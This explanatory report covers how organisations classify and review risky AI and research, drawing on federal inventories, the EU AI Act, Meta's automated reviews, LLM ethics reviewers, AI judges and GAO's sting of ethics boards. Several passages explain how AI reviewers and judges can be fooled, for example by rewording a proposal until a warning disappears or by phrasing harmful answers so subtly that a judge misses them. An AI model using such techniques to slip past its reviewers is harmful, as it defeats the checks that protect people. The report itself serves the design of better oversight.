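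One of those four shows why outsiders find it hard to judge a reclassification. The department received hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children released from its care. In 2024 it planned to use AI to help clear the backlog, partly by recommending which forms to read first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory describes a tool that extracts data from the forms and checks that they are complete, but doesn't mention ranking them. If the department dropped the ranking, the lower tier may be right, because a tool that can delay the reading of an abuse report is more dangerous than one that only extracts data and checks for gaps. If the tool still ranks forms and only the description changed, the department has avoided the safeguards.

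The Energy Department's decision could well be a correction. Its two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and helping someone draft an email isn't a principal basis for any decision. But using the same assistant to rank job applicants would be a different use and need its own classification.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate corrections from avoidance:

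- **A reason that someone else can check.** Homeland Security downgraded a visa database on the grounds that officers use it as a search tool, which an auditor could confirm by watching them. It downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.
- **Movement in both directions.** An honest second look should find some uses that were rated too low. In Homeland Security's update, a few uses moved down and one moved up.
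- **A change in the system or its use.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. If far fewer agents now use it, the new status is accurate.

The timing of a change is weaker evidence. Downgrades just before a deadline look suspicious, but deadlines also prompt people to reread their files.

Many of the disputes are about the words "principal basis". They predate the current rules, as the law and policy site Just Security criticised Homeland Security for interpreting the same test narrowly under the previous administration's memo. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that using AI to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM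 argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the AI's logic before adopting the result has supplied a separate justification for the decision. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* defends the guidance as a correction, because other agencies had been "overly cautious" and hiring takes an average of 87 days. Anex-Ries objects that the AI's summaries and recommendations will probably still strongly influence who gets the job.

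Suppose an official receives 300 applications with AI scores and reads only the 20 with the highest scores. The official's review may justify the choice among those 20, but nobody read the other 280, so they were rejected on the score alone. The agency could test how much the scores matter by mixing 30 of the rejected applications with the top 20 and having the official read them all without scores. If the official wanted to interview several of the 30, the AI had more influence than the agency assumed.

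Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be much harder to avoid. But it would also cover many harmless uses, perhaps including software that corrects the spelling in a decision letter, and the experts would have to review those too.

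### Europe's exemption

The EU's AI Act also lets providers exempt some of their systems from the high-risk tier. Systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, are high-risk by default. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights and does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, preparatory work for an assessment, or improving work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Software that files job applications by date might therefore be exempt, but software that predicts each applicant's job performance would not be.

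The provider makes this assessment itself. It has to document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. These powers could deter deliberate avoidance if regulators check often enough, but they won't do much to help providers who are honestly unsure how to classify a system. Such uncertainty is probably common, since the German organisation appliedAI couldn't clearly classify 40% of the 106 systems it assessed under a draft of the law.

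Evidence on how companies use the exemption will take time to arrive because the EU has delayed the rules. It gave the delay final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). The duties for systems in the eight areas now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, has until August 2028.

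### What a random audit can find

An organisation can check its sorting by having an expert re-examine a random sample of the low tier. Suppose it has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are high-risk, and the sorting sends 95 of these to full review and the other five to the low tier. If it sorts every low-risk case correctly, the low tier contains 905 cases, and a 5% audit covers about 45 of them.

The audit has a 95% chance of missing each misplaced case. The chance that it misses all five is about 0.95⁵, or 77%, so it has a 23% chance of catching at least one. To raise that to 95%, the expert would have to examine about 45% of the low tier, or more than 400 cases, which would defeat the purpose of sorting them.

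The audit is much better at detecting widespread errors in the sorting. If the sorting had missed 50 high-risk cases instead of five, a 5% audit would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. After ten batches like the first, the expert would have checked about 450 cases and found two or three mistakes on average, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Most of the misplaced cases would still be in use, however.

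Finding individual mistakes takes a more targeted check. Suppose four of the five misplaced cases were among 60 whose teams had avoided the high tier by answering that a person makes the final decision. An expert who checked all 60 would find those four, while random audits of 45 cases would find, on average, one mistake in every four audits. The federal equivalent is the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. At half a day each, one reviewer could check them all in 55 working days. A random sample is still necessary, because a targeted check can't find the kinds of mistakes nobody suspects.

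Someone also has to check whether the inventories are accurate. GAO recommended that Homeland Security add steps to verify its AI entries. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### When an approval should expire

Even a correct classification can become wrong when the system or its use changes. American ethics boards deal with this partly by re-reviewing studies every year and partly by requiring researchers to get approval for changes, unless a change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. Federal regulations also require boards to have a procedure for deciding which studies need someone other than the researcher to confirm that nothing important has changed.

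Yearly re-review is easy to enforce but can take a lot of work for little benefit, and the revised Common Rule dropped it for many minimal-risk studies. Re-reviewing only after a change avoids that work but relies on somebody reporting the change.

Federal agencies have to plan for reassessing high-impact uses after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The definition is sensible, but applying it involves another judgment by people who may prefer to avoid a review. Specific events are easier to check:

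- **A new model version.** The product may look the same while the model inside it behaves differently.
- **New tools.** An assistant that drafts emails becomes riskier once it can send them or make payments.
- **New users.** Tests of a homework chatbot with 16-year-olds may not show how it treats children of eight.
- **A new purpose.** Homeland Security's latest policy encourages its divisions to share AI models. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a model reviewed for one mission could raise quite different privacy problems in another. In the EU, an organisation that turns someone else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

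Staffing changes should count as well. Many federal uses of AI are in a lower tier because a person is supposed to make the decision. But *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If the people who checked an AI's output leave, the reason for its lower tier no longer applies, even if the software hasn't changed.

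A full review after every change would overwhelm most teams. England's ethics committees handle nearly two substantial amendments for every new application. If Microsoft's products needed reviews for changes at the same rate, its 2,500 product reviews a year would lead to almost 5,000 more.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a way to reduce this work for AI medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

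For the sepsis warning system, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the algorithm on newer patient records. The new version would have to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases and give false alarms for no more than 10% of patients without sepsis. It should meet those limits for men and women separately, since a good average could hide a decline for one group. The maker could not release an update under the plan if it missed any of these limits, and would need a new application to extend the system to children.

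This works when the maker can describe a change in advance and measure its effects. It would help much less with a general-purpose model whose next version might have abilities that nobody thought to list.

An expiry date helps catch changes that happen too gradually for anyone to report. Nurses, for example, might check the AI's summaries carefully in January and hardly at all by December. Waivers need an end date for the same reason. Homeland Security's new policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its bans on certain uses, and Bowman points out that these waivers don't expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply to the seven minimum practices, but it wouldn't cover a waiver of a ban found only in the department's own rules.

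## Can AI do part of the reviewing?

AI already fills in forms, looks up rules and flags possible problems for human reviewers, and at Meta it also makes some decisions. Language models find many of the ethical problems in research protocols, but the published tests are small and rarely compare a model's findings with a real board's decision.

### From filling in forms to deciding

Review involves at least four tasks that software could take over: completing the submission, finding the rules that apply, flagging risks and deciding.

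Universities are openly using AI to help draft applications. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers prompts for drafting recruitment flyers with Claude, Anthropic's model. *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes a University of Virginia project to develop a chatbot that takes researchers through the questions in a protocol. Applicants know their own studies, so they can correct a bad draft if they read it.

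Software's search for relevant rules is harder to check. A reviewer can look up a regulation that the software cites, but may never notice one it left out. Software can also invent sources. *Generative AI in animals in science* (Robinson, 2026), a letter from the chair of the committee that advises the British government on animal research, cites rates of invented content from 1 in 200 responses for the most reliable models to almost a third for the least reliable. The committee listed about a dozen possible uses of AI in ethical review and endorsed none.

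Some British organisations use AI to help flag risks. HHP's *Use of Microsoft Copilot Within Research for the Review of Study Documentation* (2026) is a procedure for NHS staff who check protocols and consent forms for trials their own organisation sponsors. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's medicines regulator uses AI to flag issues in trial applications. The regulator's approval times have more than halved, but it also made other reforms, so the improvement can't be attributed to AI alone.

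England's ethics committees have moved more slowly. In September 2024 the Health Research Authority (HRA) said it was testing AI on past applications and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, updated in May 2026, the HRA promises guidance for researchers and training for committee members, but not AI reviewing.

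None of these tools approves a study. For automated decisions, the best-documented case is Meta.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025 (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. Under the old system, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

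The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed.

Both accounts could be true if 90% of Meta's cases are low-risk. Most updates to a large app probably are. But a change that affects teenagers isn't obviously low-risk, and the team that fills in the questionnaire wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who worked in public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought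 automation could reduce duplicated work but needed human checks.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes.

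Protti's public account in March 2026 sounds more cautious than the 2025 documents. In that account, AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems while developers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a first pass and experts check for accuracy. Catching problems early helps because a team can change a design much more easily before building the product.

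It isn't clear whether the experts check every case or only a sample, or whether they read the product plans or only the AI's summary of them. Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what NPR reported.

Protti says the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures. The most useful figures would show how often experts overturned the AI's first pass, what the audits found, and whether serious problems after launch became more or less common. Meta does at least 20,000 reviews a year. If it automated 90% of them and the system wrongly cleared 1% of those, 180 products or features a year would launch with problems that a reviewer should have caught. At 0.1%, the number would be 18. Meta's audits should give it some idea of which error rate is closer to the real one.

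### Tests on research protocols

Models do fairly well at finding facts in a protocol. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues had two OpenAI models extract information from Japanese trial documents ten times each. Both models described the study design correctly every time. GPT-4o got the aims and background fully right in eight of ten runs, and the older GPT-4 did so in three.

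The researchers rated both models' consistency as "high", but they counted partly correct answers towards that rating. Consistency also depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4o listed exactly two benefits to participants in every run when the instructions were carefully written. With ordinary instructions it listed three to eight, and sometimes counted protecting personal data as a benefit. A board that weighed the risks against that list could reach different conclusions from different runs. One person scored all the answers, and the researchers did not compare them with a board's findings.

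Checking documents against a fixed standard is a little more like reviewing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI systems on 32 standard questions about the information sheets in six British trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and took about seven minutes, compared with 23 for Microsoft Copilot. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if consent forms allowed other researchers to use the data. It was right about 80% of the time, which is useful for a first look but not accurate enough for deciding whether to share someone's medical data.

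The hardest task is noticing an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out. EthicAlly, a prototype built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reads a social science proposal and returns a report with a risk score in about a minute. In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) tested the prototype on 25 fictional proposals, each written by ChatGPT around a particular ethical problem, and it found the intended problem in all but one.

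In one proposal, the surgeon who ran a ward planned to interview its patients. The consent procedure looked fine, and the proposal promised that refusing would not affect anyone's care. EthicAlly flagged the risk that patients might still feel unable to refuse their own doctor, gave the study the highest risk score and recommended an independent interviewer. A checklist that covered only whether patients would sign a consent form would have missed this problem.

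Grohmann, who built EthicAlly, also judged its answers and did not compare them with a committee's. The surgeon's study was based on a real application, so the committee's response to that application would have made a good comparison. The test also lacked a false-alarm rate and any measure of whether EthicAlly gives the same report twice. Grohmann plans larger tests and intends the tool to help researchers prepare for review, not to replace the committee.

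Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (2025), did compare models with people, though on only one proposal. It was a real plan to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about young girls and beauty products. Two ethicists reviewed it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times. The ethicists raised 12 different issues between them but had only three in common. All ten AI reports included those three. The results for some of the other issues were much less even:

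| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent from the people in the videos | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in whom the study selects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the methods can answer the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the researchers themselves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether this is research on people at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

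The last row matters because a study that isn't research on people may not need an ethics board's approval. But the university's board had approved this one as exempt after its staff checked the precautions.

The models may also raise too many issues. Both averaged 7.6 per report, and eight was the most common number. Hey and colleagues suspect this reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal. If a model raised eight issues for each of the 2,445 applications that England's committees considered at full meetings in 2023/24, reviewers would have nearly 20,000 to read, which would take about 1,630 hours at five minutes each.

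These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the tests would still have the same gaps. A convincing trial would use several hundred real protocols, including many that a board had approved without changes, and run the model on each more than once. Independent experts would then judge both the board's concerns and the model's without knowing which were which. Otherwise a model that found a danger the board had missed would seem to have made a mistake.

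### When reviewers defer to the draft

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there is good reason to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans while showing them suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 46%.

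Judging a product differs from reading a scan. A reviewer with a whole file to read might find more reasons to doubt the AI, but might also be in more of a hurry. If the AI's draft is right 19 times out of 20, a reviewer who checks it carefully will usually find nothing wrong, and may reasonably start to spend less time checking.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment that seems more reassuring at first. ICML, a machine learning conference that received over 24,000 papers in 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help. The two groups gave almost identical scores, and the conference accepted about 27% of the papers in each group.

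This wasn't a test of automation bias, though, because even the looser rule allowed reviewers to use a model only to understand papers and polish their writing, not to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. Some blamed their workload. An organisation that tells busy reviewers to use AI only for the paperwork should expect some of them to use it for the judgments too.

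It may help if reviewers write their own reviews before they see any AI output. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at another conference, ICLR, in which an AI system commented on reviews that people had already written. Of the reviewers who got comments, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative. A reviewer who has already written down an opinion is less likely to adopt the AI's without thinking, but this approach saves much less time than starting from the AI's draft. An organisation could use it for its riskiest cases, and for a random sample of the others to see how often seeing the AI's draft first changes reviewers' opinions.

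### When applicants write for the model

Applicants can use the same models that reviewers use. Northeastern gives them a prompt for a "preliminary review" of their documents against the regulations before they submit. The University of California, San Francisco is building a similar check into its application system, according to UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025).

Much of this is good. If the surgeon learns from a draft report that patients may feel pressured, and finds an independent interviewer, the study becomes safer before a committee has spent any time on it. But deleting the sentence about running the ward might also make the warning disappear, and that is much easier than finding an interviewer.

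EthicAlly found all the serious problems that Grohmann told ChatGPT to hide in research proposals, including disguised attempts at conversion therapy. But ChatGPT was only told to hide them well. A real applicant could read EthicAlly's report, reword the proposal and resubmit it until the warning stopped. This would be harder with a human committee, because each attempt takes weeks and the members may remember the last one.

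Applicants can also benefit, deliberately or not, from biases in AI reviewers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) cites research in which AI reviewers gave high scores to papers with little content and put too much weight on limitations that the researchers had disclosed. If AI reviewers did the same in product review, a team that listed its system's weaknesses would do worse than one that kept quiet, and over time teams would learn to disclose less.

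Keeping the reviewing model's instructions secret would make the model somewhat harder to game, but it would also make it harder for honest applicants to learn what to fix. It would be better for a reviewer to check facts outside the application, such as who runs the ward. A company can also keep earlier drafts, so that a reviewer can see whether a warning disappeared because the product changed or only because its description did.

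### When errors are shared

A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one missed. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss 10 of 100 dangerous products. If their mistakes are independent, the human will on average miss only one of the ten that the AI missed. If they miss the same products, all ten get through despite the second review.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between:

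| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Dangerous products missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% (same mistakes) | 10 |

In every row, each reviewer misses 10% when working alone. An organisation that tests them separately therefore can't tell whether it will miss one dangerous product or ten. It has to give both reviewers the same cases and count the ones that both miss.

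A human reviewer and an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes for several reasons. If both read a questionnaire that omits a danger, neither learns about it. Some problems are hard for any reviewer. And a person who starts from the AI's draft tends to accept its mistakes because of automation bias.

Running the same model again helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. Claude never raised bias in whom the study selects, so five runs were no better than one for finding that issue. Adding a different model helps more. Across all its runs, GPT-4o missed four of the ethicists' 12 issues and Claude missed three, but both models missed only two of the same issues. If their mistakes were independent, they would have had one miss in common on average, though the numbers are far too small to prove anything.

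Models from different companies can miss the same things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 papers submitted to ICLR to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers' ratings also distinguished papers chosen for a talk from those chosen only for a poster, but none of the models' ratings did. The human ratings aren't necessarily correct, but agreement between three models isn't the same as three independent opinions.

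Human reviewers miss errors too. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found an error planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such errors. An AI reviewer that catches problems people miss could therefore be valuable even if it misses more overall.

### When one AI scores another

Testers may ask a frontier model thousands of dangerous questions, too many for people to read every answer, so they often use another AI system, called an "AI judge", to classify the answers as harmful or not. A reviewer deciding whether to release the model may see only the percentage classified as harmful.

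Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are harmful. An AI judge catches 80% of the harmful answers, or 40, and wrongly flags 4% of the 950 harmless ones, or 38. It therefore labels 78 answers harmful, or 7.8%. It has labelled 952 answers correctly, an accuracy of 95.2%, which is only 0.2 percentage points higher than if it had called every answer harmless.

If people re-score a sample of the answers, they can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the result:

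true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.078 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or 5%.

The correction can be badly wrong if the testers reuse the old error rates for a new model. Suppose the next model also gives harmful answers 5% of the time, but in subtler language, so the judge catches only 40% of them. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge now flags 20 real cases and 38 false alarms, or 5.8%. With the old catch rate, the formula gives about 2.4%, so the new model looks half as dangerous as the last one even though it gives harmful answers just as often.

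People don't always agree on the right label either. Whether "you'll regret this" is a threat, for example, depends on the situation, and both answers may be reasonable. Testers usually check an AI judge by counting how often it chooses the same label as human raters. But if everyone has to choose one label, people and AI systems may settle such cases in different ways. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, found that testers can therefore choose a worse judge over a better one. It recommends letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, so that a judge loses points only for answers people would reject.

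Testers can avoid some of these problems by using an ordinary program instead of an AI judge where a program will do. For example, a program can check whether an AI agent deleted a file by seeing if the file is still there. For questions that need judgment, people should score a new sample of each model's answers, including answers the judge considered harmless. If they re-score only the answers it flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the harmful answers it missed.

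## How can anyone tell whether a review still catches problems?

Researchers have studied how ethics boards work much more than whether they protect anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 papers that used data to evaluate ethics review. Of these, 147 examined administrative processes, such as how long approval took, and only seven studied people who had taken part in research. None reported a controlled trial of a review method. Sixteen papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a measurable way.

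Boards' own records have the same gap. For its 2023 report, GAO questioned 11 organisations that run boards. Nine said they collected performance data, mostly on workload, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance. One surveyed research participants. Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission, but Difficult to Measure* describes an interview study in which board directors named staff qualifications and compliance as core elements of quality, but not participant protection or thoughtful review.

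### Why nobody just counts the harm

The most obvious measure, the number of people harmed in studies that a board has approved, is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Rosenfeld points out in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) that it would be very difficult to create one from people who took part in unreviewed research. Comparing one board with another would miss much of the system's effect, because researchers everywhere write their protocols knowing that a board will read them.

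Serious harm is also rare. Suppose one in 1,000 studies approved by a careful board causes serious, preventable harm, compared with two in 1,000 approved by a careless board. If each board approves 100 studies a year, the careful board will approve about one such study in ten years and the careless board about two. With numbers this small, the careless board could easily have fewer harmful studies than the careful one by chance.

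Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the independent review company Advarra, told a 2024 government webinar that participants can be hurt by something no board could have predicted, and that a bad board can approve a reckless study in which nobody happens to get hurt. He added that participants may blame the board for a researcher's mistake, or the researcher for the board's. OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises the webinar.

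Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks boards should look for evidence of their effects anyway. Medicine ideally tests a treatment before adopting it. But policy-makers, she says in *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (2024), tend to respond to a scandal with a plausible fix and collect data later, if at all. Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019) that finding out whether boards work means examining outcomes as well as procedures.

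AEREO, a consortium that Fernandez Lynch co-chairs, has turned this into practical advice. Its *Recommendations* suggest checking how well participants understood what they had agreed to, whether harmful events could have been avoided, and what taking part was like. They also warn against an "audit culture" in which boards pursue metrics for their own sake.

Participants' understanding is probably the easiest of these to measure, because every participant provides some evidence. If a board interviewed 200 people and only 80 could name the main risk of their study, it would know something was wrong with the consent process. It would still have to find out whether the approved form was unclear or the researchers had explained it badly. But these interviews would provide little evidence of whether the board notices a dangerous design, so someone also has to test the reviewers.

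### A fake device and three real boards

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested the American system with invented companies, forged documents and a medical device that didn't exist. Kutz (2009) presented the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* reports that the device, Adhesiabloc, came from a fictitious company called Device Med-Systems. It was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that GAO based it on a real product the FDA had withdrawn from the market. The device also matched several of the FDA's examples of devices with significant risk. GAO's investigators, who had no medical expertise, wrote a deliberately vague protocol from material on the internet, invented a researcher with a false CV and medical licence, and sent everything to three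 independent boards.

One of the boards, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. After the investigators rewrote the form, the board approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board took this to mean that it didn't need to assess the risks. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal studies, but the board never asked to see the results.

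The other two boards did much better. One asked for the animal results, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. They asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, so none discovered that the researcher was imaginary.

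GAO also invented a board. Its only premises were a mailbox, and its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve another clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies made enquiries. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents. Had they said yes, the clinic could have started without the board registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates. (New rules later in 2009 extended registration to boards reviewing FDA-regulated products.)

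The health department registered the fake board anyway. It then accepted the fake device company's formal promise to follow the research rules, which named the fake board as its reviewer and allowed the company to apply for federal research money. The law required the department to consider whether the named board was adequate, but three employees were handling about 600 registrations and applications a month, or nearly ten per person per working day. Officials replied that the promise was never a meaningful protection against fraud, and that a later funding application would probably expose anyone who had lied. However, staff at one of the boards that rejected the protocol said the federal approval number had made the company look credible.

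Coast complained that GAO had committed fraud to trick it. According to BioWorld, the board said that no real sponsor had ever deceived it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. The complaint about fraud is partly fair, since boards normally have to trust applicants' documents, but the other two boards received essentially the same documents and refused approval. The lack of serious harm could have been due to luck rather than careful review.

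One of the three boards GAO tested approved a dangerous study. This proved that a board could fail in this way, but three boards are too few to show how common such failures were. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO had also chosen boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start, so they may not have been typical.

### What a perfect score on 30 seeded cases means

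An organisation can run the same kind of test on its own reviewers, with many more cases. Suppose a company slips 30 seeded test cases into the queue of an AI review team over a year, and the team catches every one. If the team's true miss rate is *m*, and each case is an independent test, the chance of a perfect score is:

(1 − *m*)³⁰

A team that misses 5% of bad cases has a 21% chance of catching all 30, and a team that misses 10% has a 4% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a perfect score. That rate is 9.5%, so the team could still be missing almost one bad case in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded cases gives approximately the same answer.

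| Seeded cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the team misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team receives about 450 submissions a year, so 30 seeded cases would increase its workload by about 7%. An English ethics committee has room for only 40 to 50 full applications a year, so 30 seeded ones would take up most of its time. The Health Research Authority could instead send one seeded application to each of its 64 committees. If every committee caught the flaw, the miss rate for the whole system would be unlikely to exceed 5%, but the test would reveal very little about any one committee.

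These calculations also assume that the seeded flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. If all thirty were missing signatures, the test would show only whether reviewers notice missing signatures. A manager who wants a good score can choose easy flaws, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fake cases, perhaps because the applicant is a company nobody has heard of. It would be better for someone outside the team to write the cases, basing them on real incidents and near misses.

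Reviewers can also get a perfect score by objecting to everything, so the test needs sound cases too. If the team flags all 30 flawed products and 28 of 30 sound ones, it has hardly distinguished between them.

Some of the flaws seeded in AI submissions should be in the product rather than the paperwork. A company could submit a homework chatbot whose paperwork says it blocks conversations about self-harm, but switch the block off in the test version. A reviewer who reads only the paperwork will miss this, just as Coast missed the false claim about FDA clearance. Somebody must keep a list of the seeded products and make sure none of them launches.

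People who test AI systems often work differently. They may use only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one after seeing the last result. The formula above doesn't apply to such tests, and a tester who can stop at any time may stop after a chance run of failures and wrongly conclude that the system fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating the test as a series of bets.

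Suppose a system must answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable group of questions. A tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the system does worse. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 7/9. If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the tester breaks even on average (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1). If the system meets the standard, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however the tester picks the questions or decides when to stop. Six wrong answers in the first 20 would turn the dollar into about $22, which is good evidence that the system does not meet the standard.

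Zhou and colleagues explain that finding a weakness proves that a system has one, but passing a targeted test proves that it has none only if the tester was good enough to find any weakness that existed.

### Sending one case to several reviewers

Unlike seeded cases, duplicate review doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it can use real cases. England's Health Research Authority does this a few times a year in an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate. The authority asks researchers for permission to reuse an application that has already received a final decision, then sends it to around 20 committees. Each committee discusses the application at a meeting and returns its minutes. An analyst compares the concerns the committees raised, and the authority uses the results to plan guidance and training.

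The committees know that they are taking part in an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that this led some to raise more points than usual and others to say surprisingly little, perhaps because real applicants were waiting. In the exercise on Chinese herbal medicine, one committee raised nine themes and another raised 37.

A blind duplicate shows how much the outcome depends on who reviews the case. It can't reveal a danger that both reviewers overlook, and reviewers can agree more often without getting better at finding problems. For example, they might agree to refuse nothing, or the second reviewer might find out what the first one decided. A company could combine the two methods by sending some of its seeded cases to two teams, which would show how often each team missed the flaw and how often both did.

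### Changes, reasons and incidents

An organisation can also use its ordinary records to calculate a useful figure, the share of cases that review stopped or materially changed. The changes counted should be material because a reviewer who wants to look busy can always ask for new wording. For a clinical trial, a material change might be a lower dose or an extra blood test to catch side effects early. For an AI agent, it might be requiring a person's approval before the agent can send money.

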